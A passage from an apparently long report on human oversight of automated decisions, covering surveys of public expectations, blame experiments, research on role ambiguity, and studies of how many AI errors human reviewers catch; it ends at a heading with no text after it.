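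Trust in Level 2 systems has meanwhile grown, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). The researchers first showed respondents a video explaining the levels of automation, and their definition of Level 2 included the driver's duty to stay in control at all times. Because respondents had been told about this duty, their increased trust does not necessarily show growing complacency. Even after the explanation, 44% of drivers in 2025 were very or extremely concerned about over-reliance on Level 2 technology, and 25% about confusion over how to use it.

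Specialists share this worry. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, which measured specialists' opinions rather than drivers' knowledge.

All of these surveys cover a job that the respondents do themselves or could do. Researchers know far less about what people assume when the overseer is a stranger, such as a remote assistant who answers a driverless taxi's requests for guidance. Few people have first-hand experience that might correct a wrong idea. The share who said they had ridden in a driverless car was 5% in Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) and 7% in a survey of 8,567 American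 adults by the TBD National Center at about the same time, although 81% in the second survey knew that companies offered such rides. The operator Waymo says on its help pages that it "doesn't operate any of its cars remotely", which Koopman (2026) disputes in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. A passenger could read that line and still not know whether anyone was available to help. The 2026 edition of J.D. Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study*, which surveys people who have ridden in these taxis or observed them, adds questions on perceptions of remote-operator support, but a passenger can find that support reassuring without knowing whether the remote operator can brake the car.

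No published study appears to compare what outsiders believe an AI overseer does with what that overseer is assigned to do. ACCA's survey made a similar comparison for auditors, testing whether the public could identify the correct description of their work. A benefits agency could ask claimants how many of the 10,000 weekly decisions a person reads, then compare their answers with the 500 that reach the reviewer's screen. Without such a survey, researchers can use what agencies and manufacturers tell people to infer what protection those people expect, but the inference may be wrong.

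### Whether a human reviewer makes a decision seem fairer

Organisations that advertise human review presumably expect it to reassure people. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an experiment that found no evidence that human oversight affected how fair people considered an algorithmic decision. One null result cannot rule out a small effect, or a larger one in a different setting.

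If the result holds more widely, it complicates Ben Green's argument that ineffective review calms people who would otherwise object. A nominal reviewer may mostly reassure legislators, judges and managers, who feature heavily in Green's examples, and less often the people subject to the decisions. But perceived fairness is a poor measure of how much protection people expect. A claimant can consider the whole procedure unfair and still assume that the reviewer would notice a miscalculated rent payment.

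Much of the related research compares human decisions with automated ones, whereas a reviewed decision involves both. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 online experiment in which Lee found that Americans rated humans and algorithms about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling work. They considered algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, because they thought a machine lacked intuition and found its evaluations dehumanising. A human reviewer might therefore matter more to a rejected job applicant than to someone unhappy with a shift rota, though the experiment did not test review.

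Whether human involvement raises trust can also depend on what people have just read about AI. In the experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), participants who read about the practical benefits of AI in routine government work trusted government somewhat more than those who read about humans doing the work. Participants who read about the tensions in delegating public tasks to AI trusted it less than those who read about humans. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that many studies in this field define trust incompletely or not at all, which makes their results hard to combine.

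Polls about vehicles show a clearer demand for a person in control. In *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, Wilson (2026) reports that people in Toronto would let Waymo test its cars in the city, but only with a human driver behind the wheel. In the survey by the TBD National Center, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of a driverless car if something went wrong. People may ask for a driver because they can easily picture what a driver does. These findings don't show how many crashes people think a driver would prevent.

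### Blame when the driver and the car both fail

In the best-known experiments on blame, a car kills a pedestrian. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) described cars with two drivers to American participants. The primary driver drives, and the secondary driver monitors and steps in to correct errors. Either could be a human or a machine. When a machine drives and a human monitors, as with Tesla's Autopilot, the human is an overseer. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three of the five studies, how much each had caused the death.

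In one kind of story, the primary driver is correctly on course when the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who had made the mistake more than the other driver, by about 64 points in the first study, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. In the other kind, the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve away. Both drivers have then made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine.

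| Study | Participants | Story | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Both drivers fail to avoid a pedestrian | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | The same | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | The car hits five people when it could have hit one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | As in study 1, written as a news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people matched to the US population | The same news article | 2.6 |

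The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size varies. In the national sample, 33 of 40 demographic subgroups leaned towards blaming the human more. The same news article produced a difference of almost 11 points among online workers and less than 3 points in the national sample, which resembled the country as a whole. Respondents in that sample also gave a machine in the primary role about 66 points out of 100, so on average they held both drivers substantially to blame. Similarly, FOX 4's *Poll* reports that a majority of people an advocacy group surveyed in Austin, Dallas and Houston thought manufacturers should bear some responsibility for crashes involving driver assistance.

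People did not consistently assign extra blame to the driver whose job was to monitor. After allowing for which driver was human, the secondary driver's rating in these double failures ranged from 6.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher than the primary driver's, depending on the study. Being human increased a driver's blame more consistently than being the monitor did.

In study 2, participants also blamed the car less when a human was monitoring it. They gave a fully automated car 75.6 points of blame for hitting the pedestrian, but gave a monitored car that made the same mistake only 59.5. This reduction is part of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where an operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The national study did not include a fully automated car, so it can't show whether the wider public would also blame a manufacturer less when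 a human was monitoring.

Awad and Levine expect juries to be lenient with manufacturers when human and machine have both failed, and they suggest that federal safety rules may have to compensate. A difference of 2.6 points is weak evidence for a forecast about juries. They also argue that their results match the public reaction to two early fatal crashes, involving a Tesla and an Uber test car, after which the press focused on the human driver. But they say these crashes led them to suspect the pattern, so the match does not independently confirm it. They acknowledge that participants knew the stories were invented, and that people who hear of a real crash also encounter emotional details and other people's opinions.

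A more important limit for the expectation gap is that the stories spell out the secondary driver's job. Participants read that this driver had to monitor and intervene, and that swerving into the next lane would have killed nobody. Their ratings therefore cannot show what people assume about an overseer whose duties nobody has described, or whether they would excuse an overseer who had half a second to react or who, like the benefits reviewer, never received the file.

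### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

A radiologist who uses software to help read scans has a job closer to the benefits reviewer's. In May 2025 the journal *NEJM AI* published an experiment on how jurors might judge such a radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, Grayson Baird of Brown University led the team. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, gives the main figures.

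In one study, 1,334 American adults acted as mock jurors in an invented case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, whether the AI had found the abnormality. For the brain bleed, 50.0% held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed it, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

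The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Jurors seem to have treated the software's output as evidence of what a careful radiologist would have seen, so a correct flag led them to judge an otherwise forgivable miss as deficient performance. This is partly reasonable, because a professional who dismisses a correct warning has more to explain. But the jurors knew how the case had ended, while a radiologist looking at a flag does not know whether it is right and may have spent the morning dismissing false ones.

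One group of jurors received some of that context. They learned the software's false discovery rate, which is the share of its flags that are wrong. When this rate was 50%, the share of jurors who held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the software had flagged fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. That is about the same as when the software had also missed the bleed.

Another group of jurors learned the false omission rate, the share of scans the software marks as clear that do contain an abnormality. When the radiologist and the software had both missed the bleed, learning this rate reduced the share of jurors siding with the patient from half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Perhaps they reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if software that seldom misses one had missed it.

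The effect of disclosure probably depends on what share of flags are false. If only one flag in twenty had been false, jurors might have judged the radiologist who dismissed a correct one more harshly. AZmed promises fewer lawsuits in its title, but the experiment recorded opinions about an invented case, and real jurors hear witnesses from both sides and deliberate together. A vote on liability also doesn't show which duty the juror had in mind. Two jurors may both side with the patient, one because they think a radiologist must follow up every flag and the other because they think the radiologist should have spotted the bleed unaided.

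If real jurors react this way, radiologists who override the software face an extra legal risk when it turns out to be right. Those who want to avoid blame then have a reason to accept doubtful flags, even though part of their job is to reject the wrong ones.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment by the same team, which tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. The 282 participants considered the same hypothetical case as before, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice, even though that radiologist had still missed the abnormality and the second reading had not helped the patient. Leniency might still be reasonable if reading twice catches more abnormalities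 in general, but an experiment on jurors cannot establish whether it does. AJMC (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether a second reading would reduce blame when the software has missed the abnormality too.

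## Research on unclear job roles

Overseers can be as unsure of what their job involves as the people who rely on them. A new reviewer with vague instructions has to learn from colleagues, software and complaints what a good review looks like. Organisational psychologists have studied unclear job roles since the 1960s, among nurses, salespeople, managers and many others. Their findings are relevant to how well overseers perform their duties, but much less so to what claimants or passengers think those duties are.

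### A job as a set of expectations

Robert Kahn and four colleagues set out the main theory in their 1964 book *Organizational Stress*. They treated a job as the behaviour that other people expect of whoever holds it. A written job description records some of these expectations, but workers learn many others from instructions, praise, complaints and what their manager measures. Kahn and his colleagues called the people who hold and communicate these expectations "role senders", a term Porter later used for the people surveyed about auditors.

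Role ambiguity is a lack of clear information about what a job requires and how others will judge the work. A worker faces it when an expectation is never communicated or is too vague to act on. Role conflict occurs when expectations are clear but impossible to satisfy together. QIC-WD's *Role Stress* (2022), a research summary for American child welfare agencies, describes ambiguity as a lack of information and conflict as too much contradictory information.

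The reviewer at the benefits agency might have four role senders. The manager wants all 500 flagged files finished by Friday, which leaves less than five minutes for each in a 40-hour week. The software vendor tells reviewers in its manual to check the fields the program highlights. A regulator expects the reviewer to be competent and alert to automation bias, and so to look beyond the highlighted fields. The claimants have read their letters and expect the reviewer to read every decision.

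The manager's and the regulator's demands are both reasonable, but if a careful check takes 15 minutes, 500 of them take 125 hours, and the reviewer can't satisfy both. Clearer wording would not help, because the reviewer already understands both demands. The manual creates a different problem, ambiguity, if it doesn't say what to do when a field that isn't highlighted looks wrong. The vendor could fix that by adding one sentence.

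The claimants never speak to the reviewer, so the reviewer may never learn what they expect. In that case, their expectations cause the reviewer no confusion or strain, even though the claimants expect more than anyone else.

### Measuring ambiguity with fourteen statements

Most of the evidence comes from a questionnaire that Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published in 1970. According to QIC-WD, six of its 14 statements measure role ambiguity and eight measure role conflict. One ambiguity statement is "I know what my responsibilities are", and people who disagree with it score as having an unclear role. A typical conflict statement is "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people". In *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, Jackson and Schuler (1985) report that about 85% of research on the two concepts had used these scales. Any flaw in the questionnaire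 therefore affects most of the early research.

Critics in the early 1980s focused on the wording. The first sample statement describes a comfortable state and the second an unpleasant one, so someone who tends to agree with any statement would appear to have a clear role full of conflict. The first statement is also about oneself and the second about other people, so the two scales might partly distinguish people by how they respond to phrasing. Jackson and Schuler judged the scales satisfactory, citing two earlier evaluations, both co-written by Schuler.

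Some researchers also measured role ambiguity twice. A popular index of job tension, developed by Kahn and colleagues, includes an item about being unclear on "the scope and responsibilities of your job". People who agree with that item will naturally report role ambiguity too. Jackson and Schuler found much higher correlations between role ambiguity and tension in studies using this index than in studies using questions about symptoms such as fidgeting or bad digestion.

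A more basic limit for research on AI oversight is that the questionnaire measures how clear a job feels. A reviewer who wrongly believes the job is to check the spelling of claimants' names can honestly agree with "I know what my responsibilities are". The total score also doesn't show whose expectations are unclear. Jackson and Schuler acknowledged that existing tools were not very useful for examining a specific relationship, such as the one between an employee and a client.

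### A modest link with performance

Jackson and Schuler found about 200 relevant articles, of which 96 gave the figures needed for a meta-analysis, a statistical synthesis of many studies. They averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight, then adjusted for unreliable questionnaires and for samples in which workers' roles varied unusually little. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, while 1 or −1 means that they have a perfect one, in the same or opposite directions. The adjustments moved the average correlation between role ambiguity and general job satisfaction from −0.30 to −0.46.

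| Outcome | Role ambiguity | Samples (people) | Role conflict | Samples (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General job satisfaction | −0.46 | 56 (10,489) | −0.48 | 37 (6,314) |
| Tension and anxiety | 0.47 | 43 (7,570) | 0.43 | 23 (4,035) |
| Intention to leave | 0.29 | 25 (4,974) | 0.34 | 13 (1,915) |
| Performance, objective measures | −0.10 | 9 (1,330) | 0.02 | 3 (769) |
| Performance, rated by others | −0.12 | 17 (3,320) | −0.11 | 14 (3,119) |
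| Performance, rated by the worker | −0.37 | 11 (1,312) | −0.03 | 7 (1,037) |

Workers with ambiguous roles were clearly unhappier and tenser, but it is much less certain that they did worse work. The average correlation between role ambiguity and objective measures of performance, such as sales volume, profits and number of publications, was only −0.10, and its margin of error included zero.

If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.46 means that about 65 of every 100 workers with above-average ambiguity have below-average satisfaction, compared with 35 of every 100 with below-average ambiguity. For performance, where the correlation is −0.10, the figures are 53 and 47, so a manager who asked workers whether their job was unclear could identify the weaker performers only slightly better than by chance.

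Abramis (1994), in *Work Role Ambiguity, Job Satisfaction, and Job Performance*, combined 39 studies and concluded that ambiguity was only "very weakly" related to performance. Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, found a somewhat stronger link using a larger set of data and better information about how reliably raters judge performance. They estimated a correlation with performance of −0.21 for ambiguity and a negligible −0.07 for conflict. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so on this estimate ambiguity accounts for about 4% of the differences in performance. Splitting the workers as before gives a division of 57 to 43.

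In *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance*, Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues (2008) compared seven sources of stress across 169 samples and 35,265 employees. Role ambiguity and situational constraints (obstacles in the work setting) had the strongest negative relationships with performance. An overseer with bad tools might therefore do as poorly as one with vague instructions. Gilboa and colleagues also found that the questionnaire by Rizzo, House and Lirtzman gave smaller correlations than other scales. The early studies may therefore have understated the link, although another scale could also give a larger correlation because it measures something closer to performance itself.

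### What 80% of the explained variance means

The largest synthesis is *A meta-analytic review of 60 years of role stressor research*, which Sawhney, McCord and colleagues published in the *Journal of Vocational Behavior* in 2026. It covers 515 studies and nearly 788,000 participants, according to Perspectives on Leadership's *Not all workplace stress is created equal*. Besides ambiguity and conflict, the review includes role overload, or having more to do than one's time or abilities allow. Sawhney and colleagues found that ambiguity was the most damaging of the three for most outcomes, but conflict contributed most to burnout and intentions to leave.

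News reports made the finding on performance sound enormous. HCAMag's *Workload isn't the problem. This is the top workplace stressor* attributes 80.7% of "the decline in task performance" to role ambiguity, and HR Dive called ambiguity "the reason why productivity tanked". But Perspectives on Leadership describes the figure, just over 80%, as a share of the explained variance, which is the part of the differences between workers that the three role stressors (ambiguity, conflict and overload) can account for. That part may be small. If the stressors together explained 5% of the differences in task performance, ambiguity's share would be about 4% of the total. The figure is compatible with the modest correlation that Tubre and Collins found. It ranks ambiguity above the other two stressors, but doesn't show that most poor work comes from unclear jobs.

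### Why the correlations do not establish a cause

Almost all the studies in Jackson and Schuler's meta-analysis surveyed workers only once. An unclear job may make people work badly, but people who work badly may also come to see their job as unclear. Staw tested the second possibility in a 1975 experiment by manipulating the feedback people received about their performance. Those who thought they had done poorly were more likely to describe the situation as ambiguous.

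Role ambiguity correlated at −0.37 with workers' own ratings of their performance but only −0.10 with objective measures. This could be because people who think they have failed look for something to blame, such as an unclear role. Jackson and Schuler found this explanation provocative but saw a difficulty with it. Such people should also complain about conflicting demands, yet self-rated performance had almost no correlation with role conflict.

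Inexperience could also explain the correlation, even if ambiguity has no direct effect. New workers know less about what others expect of them and probably make more mistakes. Workers with longer tenure reported slightly less ambiguity, though this may partly be because those whose roles stayed unclear had already left.

Some experiments point towards a causal effect. In 1957 Smith planted a silent member in groups playing twenty questions, and these groups were less satisfied and performed worse than groups without one. Smith attributed the result to ambiguity about the silent person's role. But groups that Smith had warned about a very quiet member also did worse, so part of the effect may have come from having a teammate who contributed nothing. Shalit's 1977 analysis of 75 laboratory studies, in which an outside party judged how ambiguous each situation was, linked high performance to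 low ambiguity. Most of that ambiguity concerned how to do a task, whereas role ambiguity concerns what other people want from the worker. An overseer of AI faces role ambiguity when unsure which errors to look for, and task ambiguity when unsure how to find them.

### How far the averages apply to overseers

The average link between role ambiguity and performance across jobs such as nursing and sales may be a poor guide for people who oversee AI. Tubre and Collins found that the link varied with the type of job. In Jackson and Schuler's objective data, sampling error and similar artefacts accounted for less than a third of the variation between studies, which suggests that the strength of the link differs between settings.

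Ambiguity might do more harm in oversight than in some other jobs. Of the factors Jackson and Schuler examined, feedback from other people had the strongest correlation with ambiguity, at −0.58. A salesperson with vague duties can at least see whether customers buy, but a reviewer who lets an error through usually hears nothing, and the claimant who suffers from it may never complain. The reviewer could therefore misunderstand the job for years.

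The negligible correlation between role conflict and performance may partly reflect how performance is measured. Suppose the benefits reviewer resolves the conflict between speed and care by skimming. The reviewer finishes all 500 files by Friday, and the manager, who counts finished files, gives the reviewer a good rating. A study relying on that rating would show no damage from the conflict. Tubre and Collins found the weak relationship across job types and sources of ratings, so measurement cannot be the whole explanation, but the errors a reviewer missed don't appear in sales figures or a supervisor's impression.

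In Jackson and Schuler's data, more written rules and procedures went with less role ambiguity (a correlation of −0.49) but had little relation to role conflict (−0.11). For professionals, rules can even add to conflict if they require something different from what the profession teaches. For example, a radiologist whose hospital orders a quick check of the software's findings has clear instructions but may think that following them is bad medicine.

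### Overseers who marked the exam again

Studies of role ambiguity among people who oversee AI are scarce. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) with 12 people in Germany who had marked exams in computer science or psychology. The participants received a sample solution for each exercise and had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human to check the system's marks and identify possible errors.

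Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. All four groups later concluded that this method was inefficient and that they could not finish this way. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one participant complained. Another knew that the job was to oversee the AI but fell back into old marking habits because the answers were laid out like an ordinary exam. That participant might well have reported a clear role on a questionnaire.

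After reconsidering the task, participants proposed checking only some of the answers, but they disagreed about which ones. Some favoured extreme cases, such as answers with no marks or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others would focus on students whom the AI might have failed unfairly. A few preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

Two members of one computer science group had the same instructions for checking an AI's marks but looked for different errors. One looked at answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, and felt bad about taking points away from students. The other tried to save students from failing because of an AI error and found the work more satisfying. The first was protecting the exam from marks that were too generous, while the second was protecting students from marks that were too harsh. A student who hears that a person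 checks the AI's marking can't tell which kind of protection to expect.

Participants also disagreed about who was responsible for the result. In the same computer science group, the feeling that somebody had to answer for the grade, and that the AI couldn't, made the task more unpleasant. A participant in one of the psychology groups felt safer making decisions because they could share responsibility for the outcome.

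Three of the four groups asked for a clearer description of their responsibilities. When the groups designed their own screens, two deliberately left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark and kept only a button for finishing the task. One of these two also separated finding errors from fixing them. A button beside every answer suggests that the overseer should judge every answer, regardless of the written instructions.

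The participants also wanted to know how the AI reached its marks and where it was weak. One suggested that knowing so little about the system made it hard to concentrate on overseeing it. A job description alone cannot remove this kind of ambiguity, because an instruction to look for the AI's mistakes is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what mistakes it tends to make.

The workshops are better evidence of how people can misunderstand oversight than of how often they do. The 12 participants were between 20 and 32, had almost no experience marking with AI, and spent only 20 minutes on the task. Faas and colleagues had asked them to think about different approaches, so some of the uncertainty came from the design of the study. They collected participants' accounts and sketches but did not count the errors each approach caught. Marking everything again may have frustrated participants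 but been quite accurate for the answers they reached.

Still, the workshops suggest one way an unclear role can do harm that a general performance rating could miss. The participants who marked everything again were working hard and would have been doing well on an ordinary marking job.

### Clear to the overseer, clear to everyone else

The benefits example shows how differently the expectation gap depends on whether overseers understand their job and whether outsiders do. The reviewer catches 120 of the 400 weekly errors, while a careful person would catch 150. Suppose vague instructions explain that entire shortfall, which probably overstates their effect, since clarity is only weakly linked to performance. Suppose also that claimants who understood the reviewer's job would expect the reviewer to catch only the 200 errors in flagged files.

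| | Outsiders understand the job | Outsiders misunderstand the job |
|---|---|---|
| **The job is clear to the reviewer** | The agency tells both the reviewer and the claimants that the job covers flagged files only. Expected 200, caught 150, gap 50. | The reviewer knows that the job covers flagged files, but the agency tells claimants that a person reviews every decision. Expected 400, caught 150, gap 250. |
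| **The job is unclear to the reviewer** | The agency publishes an accurate description of the job but never explains it to the reviewer. Expected 200, caught 120, gap 80. | The reviewer knows only that the job is to "review decisions", and the agency tells claimants that a person reviews every one. Expected 400, caught 120, gap 280. |

Explaining the job clearly to the reviewer narrows the gap by 30 errors, whatever the claimants believe. Telling claimants the truth narrows it by 200 but doesn't correct any payments. If the agency only rewrites its letters, 280 wrong decisions still go out every week, although claimants at least know to check their own.

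Even when everyone understands the job, 250 errors get through. The agency could have assigned the reviewer too narrow a duty, even if the role is clear and the reviewer performs it well and meets the claimants' expectations. Porter would call this a deficient standard. Surveys of role ambiguity or public knowledge would not reveal the problem, because finding it requires someone to ask what the duty should be.

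Research on role ambiguity compares workers who find their job clear with workers who do not. Researchers usually question only the workers, so their results cannot show whether outsiders understand the job correctly. An auditor who knows the published standards could score very high on role clarity even if investors mistakenly expect an audit to guarantee that there is no fraud.

Owners of partly automated cars oversee the system themselves, and many misunderstand their own role. Clearer instructions could correct this. When the overseer is a reviewer or a remote assistant, an organisation has to inform both the overseer and the public, because training the overseer doesn't tell the public what the role involves.

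In 1985, Jackson and Schuler criticised their field's preoccupation with how supervisors define their subordinates' jobs, and called for research on the whole network of expectations, including those of people outside the organisation. Researchers who survey claimants at the benefits agency about the review could ask the reviewer and the manager the same questions. If the agency has never decided what the reviewer's job is, no answer can be right, and the instructions need fixing first.

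When outsiders misunderstand an overseer's job, this can eventually cause problems for the overseer too. For example, a claimant may phone to ask why the reviewer approved a decision the reviewer was never shown.

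## Experiments on how many AI errors reviewers catch

The benefits example assumed that a careful reviewer would catch three in four of the errors on their screen. Researchers can measure such a rate by giving people AI outputs, some of them wrong, and counting how many of the errors they correct. Participants usually have a clear task and no backlog, so the results give some idea of how much protection careful checking provides before workload and vague instructions reduce it.

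### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers count a hit when a reviewer corrects a wrong output, a miss when the reviewer lets it through, and a false alarm when the reviewer overturns a correct output. The hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who overturns every output never misses an error.

Write e for the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, d for the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. If the reviewer's corrections are themselves right, the share of decisions that are still wrong after review is

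e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The left-hand term is the AI errors the reviewer missed, and the right-hand term is the errors the reviewer added. Review improves on the AI alone only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f.

The benefits reviewer catches 120 of the 200 errors in the flagged files, so d is 60%. Suppose the reviewer also overturns 5% of correct decisions. Now suppose the agency did what it says in its letters and had the reviewer also read the 9,500 unflagged decisions, which contain the other 200 errors.

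| Files | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 flagged | 200 | 120 | 15 | 95 |
| 9,500 unflagged | 200 | 120 | 465 | 545 |

Reviewing the flagged files halves the number of errors in them, but reviewing the rest nearly triples the number there, because the reviewer can wrongly overturn any of 9,300 correct decisions and has only 200 wrong ones to fix. Reviewing these unflagged files would reduce errors only if the reviewer overturned fewer than 1.3% of the correct decisions. Claimants who want a person to read every file probably haven't considered this risk.

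*Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences*, a preprint, reports three experiments in which 5,798 people made 115,960 decisions modelled on real allocations of financial support to locals and immigrants. It concludes that human review did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors and may have added to them. Reviewers' political preferences also influenced which kinds of errors they made.

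### A miss is not always automation bias

Automation bias is the usual explanation when a reviewer accepts a wrong output. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice. The benefits reviewer would make an omission error by overlooking a wrong rent figure that the software had not highlighted, and a commission error by approving its mistaken recommendation to stop a payment.

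But a reviewer may also miss an error because the case is hard. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what the same person would have decided without the machine. A randomised crossover study that Bauer cites measured this. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals assessed the anterior cruciate ligament on the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. Before the test, the researchers showed them examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system when its displayed confidence was low.

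The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. In 833 of the 8,000 readings, a correct AI diagnosis fixed a mistake the clinician had made alone. In 132, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis.

Those 132 readings were 45.5% of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with the AI. Bauer cites this percentage as a failure of the awareness of automation bias called for in Article 14. It does not mean that clinicians accepted 45.5% of the AI's errors. The same clinicians had made about 1,020 mistakes without the AI.

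The rates in the formula can be calculated from the study's breakdown of outcomes. The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of readings, and the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in two-thirds of these. When the AI was right, they gave a wrong diagnosis 0.7% of the time. Clinicians and AI together were therefore wrong in 3.6% of readings, compared with 9.1% for the AI alone and 12.8% for the clinicians alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy, the most demanding of their three forms of effective oversight. The other two are taking over when a system fails and detecting its errors.

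The clinicians missed about 33 of every 100 wrong AI diagnoses. In about 19 of these cases, the clinician had been right without the AI, and in the other 14 the clinician was wrong both with and without it. The figure of 19 may slightly overstate automation bias, because people also change their minds between readings for other reasons. In a few readings, clinicians moved from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI's diagnosis was wrong.

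The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and none thought the AI had misled them. One said its mistakes were obvious. Specialists in sports medicine were misled least, 1.6 times each on average, compared with 4.5 times for orthopaedic doctors without that training. The AI also helped those doctors far more, correcting about 36 mistakes for each of them and only four for each specialist. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company and three had a patent on the model, so it would be useful for an independent team to repeat the study.

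### When the system gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied people using a system that deteriorated, unlike the knee system, whose reliability did not change during the test. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help.

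The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. But the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half had to classify the sound first and could then revise their answer.

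The AI made one mistake on the first ten recordings, so participants would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted all its answers. They were right only 81% of the time. Even if every participant missed the AI's mistake, they must also have overturned nearly one in ten of its correct answers.

On the last ten recordings, the AI was always wrong, so participants' accuracy, 58.3%, was also the share of its errors they overrode. Guessing at random would have given 50%, and anyone who realised the AI was always wrong could have reached 100% by reversing every answer. When later asked open questions about the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

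The participants still provided some protection, since from the eleventh recording on they were right more often than the AI. But they were right less often than the judge-first group had been before seeing the AI's answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible tests of successful oversight: whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and whether they do at least as well as the person alone. A hospital that promises "human oversight" should know which of these it is promising. Participants failed the first test while the AI was working well and the second once it was not.

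### Whether judging first helps

In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, making people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, participants who judged first overrode 52.1% of the AI's errors, while those who saw its answer first overrode 64.6%. The researchers had expected judging first to improve error detection. It is a natural remedy for automation bias because it gives people something to compare the AI's answer with and makes it harder to skip the work.

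This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had 24 people and individuals differed widely. But the judge-first group shows automation bias unusually clearly. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, and the group's accuracy fell after people saw those answers, which could happen only if some of them switched from right answers to wrong ones.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that a loss of confidence may explain some of this. The judge-first group's confidence in its own initial answers fell faster than its trust in the AI, even though those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system described as 96% accurate may reasonably conclude that they are the one making the mistakes.

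Judging first worked better in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge first, see an AI's recommendation first or work without AI. They read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. The two groups with AI received 12 recommendations, of which six were good and six contained a plausible error.

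When the recommendation was misleading, judging first multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.9. For example, if 40% of the other group's answers had been correct, about 56% of the judge-first group's would have been. Judging first also cut the odds of copying the misleading plan and reason in full by about 60%. When the recommendation was good, the judge-first group did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Yan points out that the experiment was not designed to show that the two orders are equally good when the advice is good, so judging first may also lead some people to reject good advice.

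The two experiments differ in ways that might explain their results. One of Yan's descriptions concerned a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed tasks. The misleading recommendation described the pupil as not engaged. A trainee who had already picked out the notes as evidence could see what the recommendation left out. A physician who thinks a heart sounds normal has an impression that is much harder to defend when the AI gives a different answer. Yan's trainees also had to choose a reason, while the physicians only had to choose between two labels. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so the explanation is a guess. Yan's reference answers were also expert opinions about classrooms, which are more open to dispute than a diagnosis.

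### The same wrong mark from a colleague

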